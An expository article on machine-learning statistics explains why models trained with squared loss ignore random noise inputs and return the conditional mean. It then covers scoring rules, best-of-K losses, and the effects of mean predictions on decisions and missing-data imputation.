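# Why squared-loss regression averages out randomness, and which training objectives preserve it

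## Conditional distributions and models with a noise input

Regression predicts an outcome Y from an input X. In machine learning, the predictor is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to minimize a loss averaged over recorded pairs of inputs and outcomes. The usual loss for numerical outcomes is squared loss, the square of the difference between the predicted and observed values.

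A network of this sort gives one answer per input, but many problems have several. One outline drawing fits many photographs, and two days with the same morning weather map can end differently. Giving the network random numbers as a second input does not solve this if it is trained with squared loss. The random numbers are meant to change the output on each run, so that many runs on the same X show the range of possible outcomes. But the trained network returns the same output for a given X every time, apart from small variations caused by imperfect training.

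Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, had a similar problem with pix2pix, a system that turns one kind of picture into another. In early experiments they gave the network Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) along with the input picture, and it "simply learned to ignore the noise". They then supplied the randomness inside the network through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and left it running after training. The output still varied only slightly. Their loss combined absolute pixel error with an adversarial term, which comes from a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, so this is not a pure case of squared loss. The follow-up, *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017), attributes the problem to the combined loss, under which a generator gains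 little by using the noise.

A result in probability theory shows that a function of an input and some random numbers can imitate the real variety of outcomes, so the network's form is not at fault. Stating the result takes a few definitions.

### The conditional distribution, its mean and its variance

The conditional distribution of Y given X = x, also called the conditional law, consists of the possible outcomes and their probabilities once X has the value x. The conditional mean is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

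m(x) = E[Y | X = x].

The conditional variance is the average squared distance of the outcome from that mean:

v(x) = E[(Y − m(x))² | X = x].

The variance v(X) measures how much the target still varies once X is known. A predictor that takes only X as input cannot have an average squared error below the average of v(X), no matter how large the network is or how much data it is trained on. This lower bound is usually called the irreducible error, a term *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) also uses. It is irreducible only for the chosen input, since a more informative X can lower it.

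Suppose Y is +1 or −1 with probability one half each, whatever X is. Then for every x, the conditional variance is v(x) = 1 and the conditional mean is m(x) = ½·(+1) + ½·(−1) = 0, a value that Y never takes. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) makes the general point that when a distribution has two peaks, the mean can fall between them and describe neither.

When Y has several components, the mean and variance of each also leave out how the components depend on one another. Suppose Y consists of ten numbers that always agree, all +1 or all −1, with equal chance. Each number has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has two possible values. If each number were instead +1 or −1 independently with equal chance, the means and variances would be the same, but Y would have 1,024 possible values. Shen and colleagues simulated ten labels of this kind and varied how strongly they depended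 on one another. A neural network that predicted each label separately got the individual probabilities nearly right at every setting, but its estimate of the joint distribution became steadily worse as the dependence grew.

### Conditional generators

A conditional generator is a function G(X, Z) of the input X and a noise input Z, which consists of random numbers that a program draws independently of the data. In *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling*, Zhou, Jiao and colleagues (2021) require that for each x the output G(x, Z) have exactly the distribution of Y given X = x. To sample, one draws Z from a simple distribution and computes G(x, Z). In the running example, Z can be drawn from the standard normal distribution, with G equal to +1 if Z is positive and −1 otherwise.

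Such a function fully determines the conditional distribution. The average of many draws G(x, Z₁), G(x, Z₂), … approximates m(x), their spread approximates v(x), and the fraction of draws in which an event occurs approximates its probability. Ordinary regression with additive noise is the special case G(x, Z) = m(x) + Z, where Z has mean zero. In that case, the output distribution has the same shape at every x and only its centre changes. With a general G, the distribution can have one peak at one input and two at another.

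Zhou and colleagues point out that fitting a separate sampler for each x is feasible only when X takes a handful of values, so a continuous X requires a single function that takes both x and the noise. In practice the noise enters the network much as any other input does. Chai, Fan and Gu (2026), in *Neural Generative Distributional Regression*, join it to X at the first layer, and their illustration has three input numbers and one noise number. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) describes a current use in networks that imitate physical simulations. A vector of independent Gaussian numbers enters an otherwise deterministic network, typically through its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it. Generating another possible forecast takes a new vector and one pass through the network.

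### The noise-outsourcing lemma

A suitable G exists for ordinary kinds of data. Let X and Y be any random quantities, with Y taking values in a standard Borel space. By the noise-outsourcing lemma, there is a function G and a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X, such that (X, G(X, U)) has exactly the same joint distribution as (X, Y).

The condition on Y is mild. A space is standard Borel if its points can be matched one-to-one with a Borel subset of the interval from 0 to 1 by a map that is measurable in both directions. *Exchangeable Laws in Borel Data Structures* (2022) lists constructions that preserve this property, including countable products, so vectors of measurements, images and time series all qualify. In that version of the lemma, X can take values in any measurable space.

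When Y is a single number, the proof is a recipe. Write F(y | x) for the probability that Y is at most y when X = x. This is the conditional cumulative distribution function, and it climbs from 0 to 1 as y increases. Its inverse, the conditional quantile function, is

Q(u | x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) is at least u.

Suppose we draw U and output Q(U | x). The output is at most y exactly when U is at most F(y | x), which has probability F(y | x) because U is uniform. The output therefore has the same cumulative distribution function as Y given x, and hence the same distribution.

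In the running example, F is 0 below −1, 1/2 from −1 up to just below +1, and 1 from +1 onward. So Q(u | x) is −1 for u up to 1/2 and +1 above it, and the recipe produces −1 or +1 with equal probability.

A Y with many coordinates can be encoded as a single number between 0 and 1. The quantile recipe generates that number, and decoding it gives Y, so one random number is enough even for a whole image. However, a tiny change in the encoded number can produce a completely different image, and Shen and colleagues warn that such a G can be highly discontinuous. This is a problem because neural networks approximate continuous functions best. They also prove that a continuous G exists if the joint density of X and Y is continuous and positive everywhere, and its marginal densities are continuous and finite. The construction uses one noise number for each coordinate of Y and generates the coordinates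 in turn, each from its quantile function given X and the coordinates before it.

G is never the only solution when the output varies for a given x. Since 1 − U is uniform whenever U is, Q(1 − U | x) has the same distribution as Q(U | x). In the running example, any rule that assigns +1 to half of the noise values and −1 to the other half is correct. Chin, Jou and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* that neither the function nor the noise is unique in general. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2024) observe in *Generative Modeling* that, for vectors, even the inverse isn't uniquely defined until the coordinates are put in order.

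The running example does not meet the continuity condition, because its two outcomes are isolated points and G has to jump between them. No continuous function of Gaussian noise can make that jump without sometimes landing in the gap. A very small network gets close, however. Consider

G(x, Z) = max(0, 100Z + 1) − max(0, 100Z − 1) − 1,

which needs only two hidden units of the most common type. It returns +1 when Z is above 0.01, −1 when Z is below −0.01, and something in between in fewer than one per cent of draws. Shen and colleagues remove even this remainder for two-valued outcomes by taking the sign of the network's output.

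So a good generator exists, and here an almost trivial network can represent it. The objective must be why training with squared loss does not find it, since the constant output 0 has a lower average loss than the correct coin toss. The lemma does not show how to choose a better objective. Nareklishvili and colleagues say explicitly that it proves only that G exists, without giving a procedure for learning G from data or an estimate of how much data that would take.

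### Randomness in the data and noise in the model

Y and Z are random for different reasons. Y varies for a given X because X leaves out some of what determines the outcome or because the process itself is random, while Z varies because a computer program draws new numbers.

The lemma can make this difference easy to miss. In a common formulation, Y = G(X, U) holds for the actual outcome in each case, and Chin and colleagues accordingly describe U as encoding the variability in Y that X does not explain. Nobody observes U, and because G is not unique, there is no single correct value of U to add to the training records. The Z that a program draws during training is independent of Y as well as of X, so a positive Z carries no information about whether the recorded outcome is +1.

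A generator can therefore have exactly the right distribution and still produce draws that differ from the recorded outcomes. In the coin-toss example, this happens half the time. A loss that compares draws with recorded outcomes one at a time penalizes even a correct generator for these mismatches.

### Point losses and scoring rules

A point loss, such as squared error or absolute error, compares one predicted value with one observed value. The mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that reporting the mean minimises the expected loss only if the loss is a Bregman function, of which squared error is the most familiar example. Changing the point loss may change which summary is best, but the best prediction is still a single value.

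A scoring rule compares a whole predicted distribution P with one observed value y and returns a penalty S(P, y). It is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when P is the true distribution. If the true distribution can tie with a wrong one, but never lose to it, the rule is merely proper. (Some authors reward good forecasts instead of penalising bad ones, which reverses the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also warn that "score" on its own usually means something else in statistics, the gradient of the log density.)

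The running example shows the difference between a proper scoring rule and a strictly proper one. Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that Y will be +1, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if it is and p² if it is not. This is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a fair coin, the expected penalty is ¼ + (p − ½)², so p = ½ is the only best answer. The Brier score is strictly proper for two-valued outcomes. A rule that penalises a predicted distribution by the squared error of its mean is proper, since no forecast does better than the truth, but it is not strictly proper. The true distribution, a fair coin on +1 and −1, has mean 0 and an expected penalty of 1. A forecast that Y will certainly be 0 has the same mean and the same expected penalty, even though it is always wrong.

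### One outcome for each input

Training data rarely contain many outcomes for the same input, although learning a conditional distribution may seem to require them. A continuous X almost never takes the same value twice, and weather records contain only one continuation of each day's weather. Shen and colleagues used ecological survey records of 242 plant species on 1,200 arctic plots, with half the plots for training. Each plot shows only one of the 2²⁴² conceivable patterns of presence and absence.

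One outcome per input is nevertheless enough in principle. Averaging a scoring rule over pairs (X, Y) is the same as averaging over Y at each fixed x and then averaging over x. If the rule is strictly proper, the true conditional distribution is the only minimiser of the inner average, so it is also the only minimiser of the overall average, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. Waghmare and Ziegel state this as a theorem, along with the converse that only strictly proper rules have this property for every pair of X and Y. They compare this with the way the conditional mean minimises expected squared error.

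With finite data, a flexible model can fail to capture the randomness in Y, whatever loss it is trained with. In the running example, the training pairs show +1 at one input and −1 at another close by, but never both at the same input. A network flexible enough to memorise these pairs could reproduce every recorded outcome perfectly, as if X determined Y. To learn that both outcomes are possible, a model has to pool neighbouring inputs, which requires enough data for its flexibility or a limit on how fast its predictions can change with X.

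## Why squared loss makes a model ignore its noise input

Squared loss penalizes a model both for varying its output and for getting the average wrong. Expanding the square shows how large the first penalty is.

### Three terms in the expected loss

Let Z be independent of the pair (X, Y), and write g(X) = E[G(X, Z) | X] for the model's average output at X, taken over the noise. The error of a single draw splits into three parts:

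Y − G(X, Z) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − g(X)] + [g(X) − G(X, Z)].

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross products. Now hold X fixed. The middle bracket is then a constant, and the other two average to zero, by the definitions of m and g. Any product that contains the middle bracket therefore averages to zero. The remaining product multiplies the first bracket by the last. Since Y and Z are independent, its average is the product of their averages, which is again zero. Only the squares survive:

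E[(Y − G)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²] + E[Var(G | X)].

For vectors, the squares become squared lengths and the variances are summed over the components.

The first term is the irreducible error, which no choice of G affects. Nobody knows its value in a real problem, because it depends on the true distribution. *A Novel Information-Driven Strategy for Optimal Regression Assessment* (Castro, Ramírez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a threshold on the squared error therefore cannot guarantee that a regression has reached its optimum. The second term is the systematic error, the squared distance between the model's average output and the conditional mean. The third is the variance of the output across draws of Z, which enters the loss at full weight.

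The same algebra gives the classical split of prediction error into squared bias, variance and noise. In that split, the randomness comes from the choice of training set, and the variance measures how much predictions change between training sets (*On Generalization and Regularization in Deep Learning*, 2017). *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* (Lee, Ha and Kim, 2019) applies the split to generators with a noise input and concludes that squared loss pushes the variance of their output to zero. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves the version for a forecaster without noise, which has only the first two terms, and stresses that it is an exact identity.

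The last two terms cannot be negative. Both are zero only when G(X, Z) = m(X) for almost every Z, so this is the unique minimiser. In the running example, the terms come out as follows:

| Generator | Variance of Y | Systematic error | Variance of output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +½ or −½ with equal chance | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 1¼ |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
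| Always +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a generator that returns +a or −a at random has an expected loss of 1 + a². Minimizing the loss shrinks a to 0, a value the target never takes. The correct generator, with a = 1, has a loss of 2, which is twice the minimum and the same as always answering +1. The factor of two holds for any distribution, because a correct generator's output varies exactly as much as the target does.

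Under squared loss, a model that ignores its noise input is the optimum, so a larger network or a better optimiser will only get closer to it. This differs from mode collapse, in which adversarial training fails to reach its optimum.

### What happens to the weights on the noise

The simplest generator with a noise input is G = b + uZ, where Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Its expected loss in the running example is 1 + b² + u². The slope of this loss with respect to u is 2u, so each step of gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of u. With a step size of 0.05, that fraction is a tenth, so if u starts at 1, it falls to about 0.005 after 50 steps.

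In practice, training works from sampled records. For one record y and one noise draw z, the slope is

−2zy + 2zb + 2uz².

The first part pushes u up when the noise and the outcome have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. With fresh noise, both happen equally often, so the pushes cancel. The second part also cancels, because z is positive as often as negative. Only the third part always pushes u towards 0. The weight therefore shrinks and then jitters around zero. The size of the jitter depends on the step size and on how many records each step averages over. This jitter can cause some of the slight variation left in trained networks.

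*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives a matching formula for noise added to the ordinary inputs of a two-layer linear network. The noise increases the expected squared error by the noise variance times the sum of the squares of the network's combined weights. A weight on an ordinary input can still reduce the error overall because the input helps to predict Y, but a weight on Z only increases the error because Z doesn't help to predict Y.

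Depth slows this process. If the noise passes through two weights in turn, so that G = uvZ, the loss is 1 + u²v², and the gradient for each weight gets smaller as the other weight shrinks. Starting from u = v = 1 with the same step size, the product is still about 0.09 after 50 steps. A deep network's output can therefore keep varying with the noise for a long time, although this variation never lowers the squared loss.

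### Why independent noise cannot improve a point prediction

For any point loss, including squared loss, at least one fixed noise value does as well as random noise. When the noise is fixed at a value z, the generator G(·, z) is a deterministic predictor. The generator's expected loss with random noise is the average of these predictors' expected losses over z, so at least one of them has a loss no higher than that average.

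Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From Feed-Forward to Flow*, state the result input by input. If the noise is independent of the target once X is known, then learning the noise value does not change the expected loss of any candidate prediction, so it does not change which predictions are best. When there is a single best prediction, the optimal model ignores the noise. When several tie, the noise can only choose among them. It follows that an optimal model cannot reproduce a distribution that gives positive probability to outcomes outside the tied set. (In their toy test, a flow model run for a single step from pure noise returned almost exactly the conditional mean.)

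The argument assumes that the loss does not depend on Z. If a program draws a random quantile level and gives it to both the network and a quantile loss, the best prediction changes with the level, so the network has to use the level to minimize the loss.

### Means, medians, quantiles and features

The other Bregman losses also lead to the mean. Each comes from a strictly convex function φ and equals the gap, at y, between the curve of φ and its tangent at the prediction a:

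D(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a).

Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². For noise independent of the data, the expected loss splits much as before:

E[D(Y, G)] = E[D(Y, m(X))] + E[D(m(X), G)].

The second part is zero only when G equals m(X). Every strictly convex φ therefore gives the same collapsed generator, even though the losses penalise large errors differently.

Minimising absolute error gives the conditional median instead. Quantile loss is minimised by the τ-quantile, because the penalty is τ per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high. For the fair coin and τ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 − 0.4a for predictions a between −1 and +1 and rises again above +1, so the best prediction is always +1. Unlike 0, +1 is a real outcome of the coin, but a model that always returns +1 has collapsed just as completely as one that always returns 0, so sharp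 outputs don't prove that a model has kept the randomness.

Another common choice is to compare features, the numbers that a separate pretrained network computes from an image. Lee and colleagues class this "perceptual" loss with the reconstruction losses because it has the same form. If the model predicts the features directly under squared error, it returns their conditional mean. Song and Lee (2026) describe this in *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* for world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment. A deterministic world model that works on image features returns an average of the possible futures.

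If the model must produce an outcome whose features are then compared with those of the actual outcome, the best choice is the outcome with features closest to the mean features. Suppose the features of a number y are the pair (y, y²). In the running example, the mean features are (0, 1), which no number has. The numbers with the closest features are about +0.71 and −0.71, and neither ever occurs in the example.

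### When several predictions tie

Those two numbers tie, so a generator can switch between them without any penalty. Absolute error in the running example is a more extreme case. For any a between −1 and +1, the expected loss is

½(1 − a) + ½(1 + a) = 1.

Every value in the interval is a median, and any random choice within the interval has loss 1. The constant 0, the correct coin toss, and a coin that lands on +1 nine times out of ten all have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't force collapse, but it doesn't favor the correct distribution either. Gradient descent doesn't favor it either, because the average slope on u is zero as long as the outputs stay inside the interval, so the network may keep whatever variation it starts with.

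If +1 had probability 0.51 instead, it would be the only median, and the optimal generator would return it every time. Exact ties are unlikely in most real data, so absolute error usually forces collapse too.

### Blurred frames in early video prediction

Video prediction made the averaging visible. Suppose a bright ball on a dark background will appear in one of three places with equal chance. The mean frame shows three balls, each at a third of the brightness. The median frame, computed pixel by pixel, shows no ball because each pixel is dark in at least two of the three cases.

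In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), Mathieu and colleagues first tried a better architecture. The network started with a 4-by-4-pixel version of the next frame and repeatedly doubled the resolution to 32 by 32, correcting the enlarged image at each stage. The predictions were still blurry. They then changed the objective, adding an adversarial loss and a loss on the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels.

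The loss on brightness differences can sharpen edges, but it is a point loss on image features, so it doesn't reward a network for using independent noise. Lee and colleagues report that this video model, like pix2pix, ignored the noise its developers gave it. They also mention two systems for filling in missing parts of images whose developers reported better results without noise. These models combined a reconstruction loss with an adversarial one. Measurements show that this combination reduces diversity, as discussed under adversarial training.

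Similar errors still occur in 3D reconstruction. Wang and colleagues report that DUSt3R, a network that estimates the 3D position of every pixel, often places points in the empty space between a foreground object and the wall behind it. A pixel at the object's edge could belong to either surface, and the estimate falls between them.

### Noise that is not independent of the target

Independence was needed only to remove the last cross product. Without it, the expected squared loss has a fourth term:

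− 2E[Cov(Y, G | X)].

If the output tends to move with the outcome, this term can offset the output's variance. Suppose a generator returns +a or −a with equal chance, and its sign agrees with Y with probability q. Its loss is 1 + a² − 2a(2q − 1), which is lowest at a = 2q − 1. The best a is 0 for q = ½, as before, and ½ for q = ¾. It reaches 1 only when the signs always agree.

A developer can create such agreement, perhaps by accident, by drawing each training record's noise value once and reusing it whenever the record comes up. In the population the noise is still independent of the outcome, but a finite training set contains chance correlations. With n records of the coin toss, the best weight on a single noise number has a magnitude of roughly 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records, so a small model still collapses almost completely. A large network can use the stored noise as each record's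 ID and memorise the outcomes, which brings the training loss to zero.

When this network later receives new noise, its output varies in a way that depends on what the network does between the stored noise values. If it copies the outcome stored with the nearest noise value, new draws give +1 and −1 about equally often, which happens to be correct. If it interpolates smoothly, many draws fall between −1 and +1. Even the network that copies outcomes has a squared loss of 2 on held-out records, while the constant 0 has a loss of 1. A developer who stops training when the held-out loss starts to rise would therefore keep the collapsed model.

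A network that memorises outcomes from X alone does not need Z. Song and Lee calculate that, for squared error, memorising the outcomes lowers the training loss by the whole conditional variance.

A more deliberate method is to compute Z from the target during training. In the running example, let Z be Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best prediction under squared loss is E[Y | Z] = tanh(Z), a smooth curve from −1 to +1. The loss drops from 1 to about 0.45, and the output has a variance of about 0.55. The model still returns a mean, but now over the outcomes compatible with both X and Z. Adding less noise to Y brings the outputs closer to −1 and +1.

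At sampling time there is no target to compute Z from, so the program must draw Z from another source, and the output is right only if those draws are distributed like the Z values in training. Variational autoencoders, a likelihood-based method, add a penalty that keeps the two distributions close. *Start Where the Data Are* (2026) uses a mixture of simple distributions fitted to the training data. For each target, the training program picks a component that is likely to have produced it and draws the noise from a distribution centred on that component. At sampling time, the program draws the noise from the whole mixture. With one narrow component around −1 and another around +1, the noise would almost determine the coin toss, and even a model trained with squared loss would produce two clearly separated outputs.

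*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) shows that moving from informative to uninformative noise is difficult. Its generator first learns to reconstruct targets from heavily noised copies, which still contain some information about the originals. After this stage, the samples it generates from pure noise are poor, and they become good only after a second stage of training with a loss that compares distributions.

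### Best-of-K losses

A best-of-K loss keeps the noise independent but compares the observed outcome with a set of outputs instead of one. For each record, the model produces K candidates, and only the one nearest to the outcome counts. With K = 1, this is ordinary squared loss. With larger K, identical candidates do no better than a single one, so varying them can lower the loss. The argument that the model will ignore independent noise therefore no longer applies.

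In the older form, winner-takes-all training, the network has K separate outputs and no noise input. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) explains that, at the optimum, each output is the mean of the outcomes closer to it than to any other output. With two outputs, the network reaches zero loss on the running example by placing one at −1 and the other at +1. When there are more possible outcomes than outputs, each output still averages over its own group.

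But the outputs' positions do not give the probabilities. A coin that lands on +1 nine times out of ten also gets one output at each value. Letzelter and colleagues therefore train a second set of outputs to estimate the probability of each group. They prove that the resulting estimate converges to the true conditional distribution as K grows, under regularity conditions and if training finds the global minimum. Without those probabilities, the outputs are spread too evenly. For large K and outcomes with d dimensions, their density is proportional to the true density raised to the power d/(d + 2), which is the cube root when d = 1.

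The noise-driven form draws K independent values of Z and computes one candidate from each. Two draws are not enough to recover the coin toss in the running example. With the correct coin toss, both candidates are wrong a quarter of the time, with a squared error of 4, so the expected loss is 1. Always outputting 0 gives the same loss. The minimum is 2/3, achieved by a generator whose output is uniform between −1 and +1.

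To see why, let F(t) be the probability that the output is at most t. The expected loss for K draws is the integral over t from −1 to +1 of

(1 − t)F(t)ᴷ + (1 + t)(1 − F(t))ᴷ.

Minimising this separately at each t gives

F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = ((1 + t) / (1 − t))^(1/(K − 1)).

For K = 2, the solution is the uniform distribution. As K grows, F(t) approaches ½ everywhere inside the interval, so the outputs gather at the two ends. The share of outputs between −0.9 and +0.9 falls from 63% with three draws to about 10% with 16.

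If the generator can only return −1 or +1, the fair coin is optimal for every K from 2 upward. Song and Lee use a formula for the optimal probabilities when all outputs lie on the possible outcomes. For an unfair coin that lands on +1 nine times out of ten, the formula gives the right probability at K = 2, but only about 54% at K = 16. This is because missing a rare outcome adds a large loss, while common outcomes need few of the 16 candidates. The probabilities from Song and Lee's trained networks matched the formula to within 0.01.

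Thiede and Brahma (2019) derived the distribution that the minimiser approaches for continuous outcomes when the loss uses plain rather than squared distance, in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*. They divide the line into small bins. If the generator puts probability P in a bin, about KP of the K candidates land there, and the expected distance from an outcome in that bin to the nearest candidate is proportional to 1/(KP). The total loss is then proportional to the sum over bins of P_true/P. With the probabilities adding up to 1, this sum is smallest when P is proportional to the square root of P_true. The best generator is therefore more spread out than the true distribution, with twice the variance if the true distribution is normal.

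Their proof covers one dimension and large K. The result also fits their data on vehicles on a California highway, where they trained a generator with 100 candidates to predict positions up to 4.8 seconds ahead. If the generator had learned the square root of the true density, squaring its estimated density should recover the true one. The exponent that best fitted the observed positions over all three time steps was 2.00, and the correction improved the likelihood of held-out positions at every step. On pedestrian data, the correction helped for the first two time steps and then failed, probably because the generator had not learned the distribution well enough at later steps.

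In many dimensions, the samples can instead have too little spread. Song and Lee show that for a normal distribution with the same spread in each of d directions, when d is large, the best generator's spread is the true spread times e/√d, where e is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws. For K = 16, e is 1.77, so in 100 dimensions the samples have less than a fifth of the true spread. The formula is correct at K = 1, where the spread has to be zero, but it is hard to reconcile with Thiede and Brahma's ten-dimensional simulation, which suggested too much spread even for small K. On real robot video, Song and Lee found that samples varied in only one to three directions for a given context, and that training with 64 candidates still did worse than multi-step flow matching, a method that generates each sample in many small steps.

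The method did much better when the possible futures were few and distinct. With 16 candidates, Song and Lee's model covered them more fully than 50-step flow matching did. A large K also weakens the incentive to memorise the training outcomes. For a generator that already models the coin toss correctly, memorising them would lower the best-of-K loss by 4/2ᴷ, or about 0.00006 for 16 candidates.

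## Which uses of a prediction need more than the mean

A model that returns the conditional mean minimizes expected squared loss. Whether the mean is good enough depends on what someone computes from it.

### The linearity test

Suppose we want to predict g(Y), such as the damage from a flood of height Y. Its expected value is E[g(Y) | X], but a program that has only the mean m(X) computes g(m(X)). If g is linear, with g(y) = a + by, the two are equal for any distribution of Y, because E[a + bY | X] = a + b·m(X).

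If g is curved, it can be expanded around the mean m:

g(Y) ≈ g(m) + g′(m)(Y − m) + ½g″(m)(Y − m)².

Averaging over Y removes the middle term and turns the last square into a variance:

E[g(Y) | X] − g(m(X)) ≈ ½ · g″(m(X)) · v(X).

The error from applying g to the mean is about half the curvature of g times the conditional variance, and this is exact when g is quadratic. In the running example with g(y) = y², the true average is 1, applying g to the mean gives 0, and half the curvature times the variance is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1. When g curves upwards, as costs often do, using the mean underestimates the true average.

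With several outcomes, the covariances matter too. The ten numbers described earlier are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Their total exceeds 5 half the time if they always agree and 5.5% of the time if they are independent, although their means are the same in both cases.

A developer who knows g in advance can keep squared loss and avoid the error by training the model to predict g(Y) instead of Y. The conditional mean of g(Y) is then the right answer. This doesn't work if the users and their functions g are unknown at training time, or if the next step needs one possible outcome rather than an average. For example, a robot that can steer left or right around an obstacle should not act on the average of the two.

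### Thresholds and unequal costs

The curvature formula fails when g is a threshold function, which jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose Y is standard normal for every X, and an alarm should sound when Y exceeds 1, which happens in 15.9% of cases. The mean is always 0, so an alarm based on the mean never sounds. Yet the formula gives an error of zero, because g is flat around 0.

A more informative input reduces the problem. If X and Y are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the mean of Y given X is 0.5X. This mean exceeds the threshold of 1 only when X exceeds 2, which happens in 2.3% of cases. At X = 1, the mean is 0.5, but Y still has a 28% chance of exceeding the threshold.

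The chance needed to justify an alarm depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an event is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of an event exceeds 20%. Here, that happens when X exceeds 0.54, which is 29% of cases. Lowering the threshold on the mean to 0.27 would produce the same alarms, but only because Y has the same spread at every X. If the spread varies, two inputs with the same mean can have very different chances of an event.

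Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, studied a wind farm that has to commit to a power level six hours ahead. In their model, the turbines reach full power at a wind speed of 15 metres per second and shut down for safety above about 22, which covers about 5% of observations. With power measured as a fraction of the maximum, the cost of committing to a level a is

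−a + λ · (shortfall)²,

where the shortfall is the amount by which actual power falls below a, and λ sets the penalty.

Suppose the wind will be either 16 or 24 metres per second with equal chance, and λ is 5. The mean wind speed is 20, at which the turbines run at full power, so an operator who relies on it commits to a = 1, at an expected cost of −1 + 5 · ½ = 1.5. The best commitment is 0.2, with an expected cost of −0.1. Predicting the mean power instead of the mean wind speed helps, but an operator who treats the mean power of ½ as certain still commits to 0.6, at an expected cost of 0.3.

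Raeth and Ludwig's experiment compared generative models with each other, so it does not measure the harm from using the mean. They trained models with the energy score, a strictly proper scoring rule computed from samples, then added the cost of the resulting decision to the loss. With λ = 5 and most of the weight on the decision cost, a diffusion model, which generates each sample in many steps, made decisions that cost 11% less in winds near or above the shutdown speed, and the gap between its predicted and actual costs there fell by 22%. But the cost of its decisions across all wind speeds hardly changed. For a model that generates samples in one pass, the gain in high winds was less consistent. A model trained on the whole distribution can therefore still be inaccurate where data are rare and mistakes are expensive.

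### Filling in missing data

Imputation means filling gaps in a data set so that ordinary analyses can run on it. Many programs fill each gap with a prediction, usually the conditional mean.

Suppose X and Y are standard normal with correlation 0.5, and a random half of the Y values are missing. If each missing value is filled in with the mean of Y given X, which is 0.5X, the filled-in values have variance 0.25. The observed values still have variance 1, so the completed column has variance ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.625. The covariance with X remains 0.5 in both halves, so the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.5/√0.625, or about 0.63.

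The alternative is to fill each gap with a random draw from the conditional distribution, which here means adding normal noise of variance 0.75 to the mean:

| Quantity | True value | Gaps filled with the mean | Gaps filled with draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of Y | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Slope of Y on X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope of X on Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
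| Share of Y above 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Replacing Y with its predicted mean leaves the slope of Y on X unchanged, because the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of X, and the covariance is linear in Y. The other quantities can change because they involve the square of Y or a threshold.

van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, found the same pattern in simulations with two predictors and half the outcomes missing. When the predictors explained little of the outcome, filling in the mean lowered its standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82 and raised its correlation with the main predictor from 0.48 to 0.60. The share of values above the true 90th percentile fell from 10% to 5.4%. The slope of the outcome on the predictor stayed at 0.40. Random draws restored all of these quantities but doubled the squared error, from 0.40 to 0.80. When the predictors explained most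 of the outcome, the distortions were much smaller, with the correlation rising only from 0.87 to 0.90.

Filling gaps with predictions can even be worse than discarding incomplete records. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) simulated a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 and estimated the value below which a tenth of it lies, which is 0.1. The gaps were more common at some values than at others, so using only the observed values gives about 0.106. Two popular methods that fill in predictions, missForest and nearest-neighbour imputation, were further off on average, while three that make random draws came close to 0.1. In smaller samples, Näf's 95% confidence intervals after nearest-neighbour imputation contained the true value only 35% of the time with 1,000 records and 45.5% with 2,000.

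Benchmarks can hide the problem because developers commonly delete some known values, impute them and measure the squared error, which favours the mean. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) warns that this tends to select methods that artificially strengthen the dependence between variables. Näf recommends imputing each deleted value several times and using the energy score to evaluate the draws as a set. In the uniform example, this ranked the three methods that draw values above the two that predict them.

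*Emputation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the energy score for training. Its neural network receives the observed values, a record of which values are missing, and random noise in place of the missing ones. During training, the program hides some known values, and the network learns to generate them. The method was tested on three public data sets (concrete strength, wine and a power plant), with 20% or 40% of the values missing and 100 repetitions. In most settings, it reproduced the distribution of the complete data better than five other methods.

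The comparison with missForest shows that the two criteria can rank methods differently. On the concrete data with 20% of values missing completely at random, missForest had the lower root mean squared error, 0.557 against 0.619. But in most settings, its completed data were further from the true distribution.

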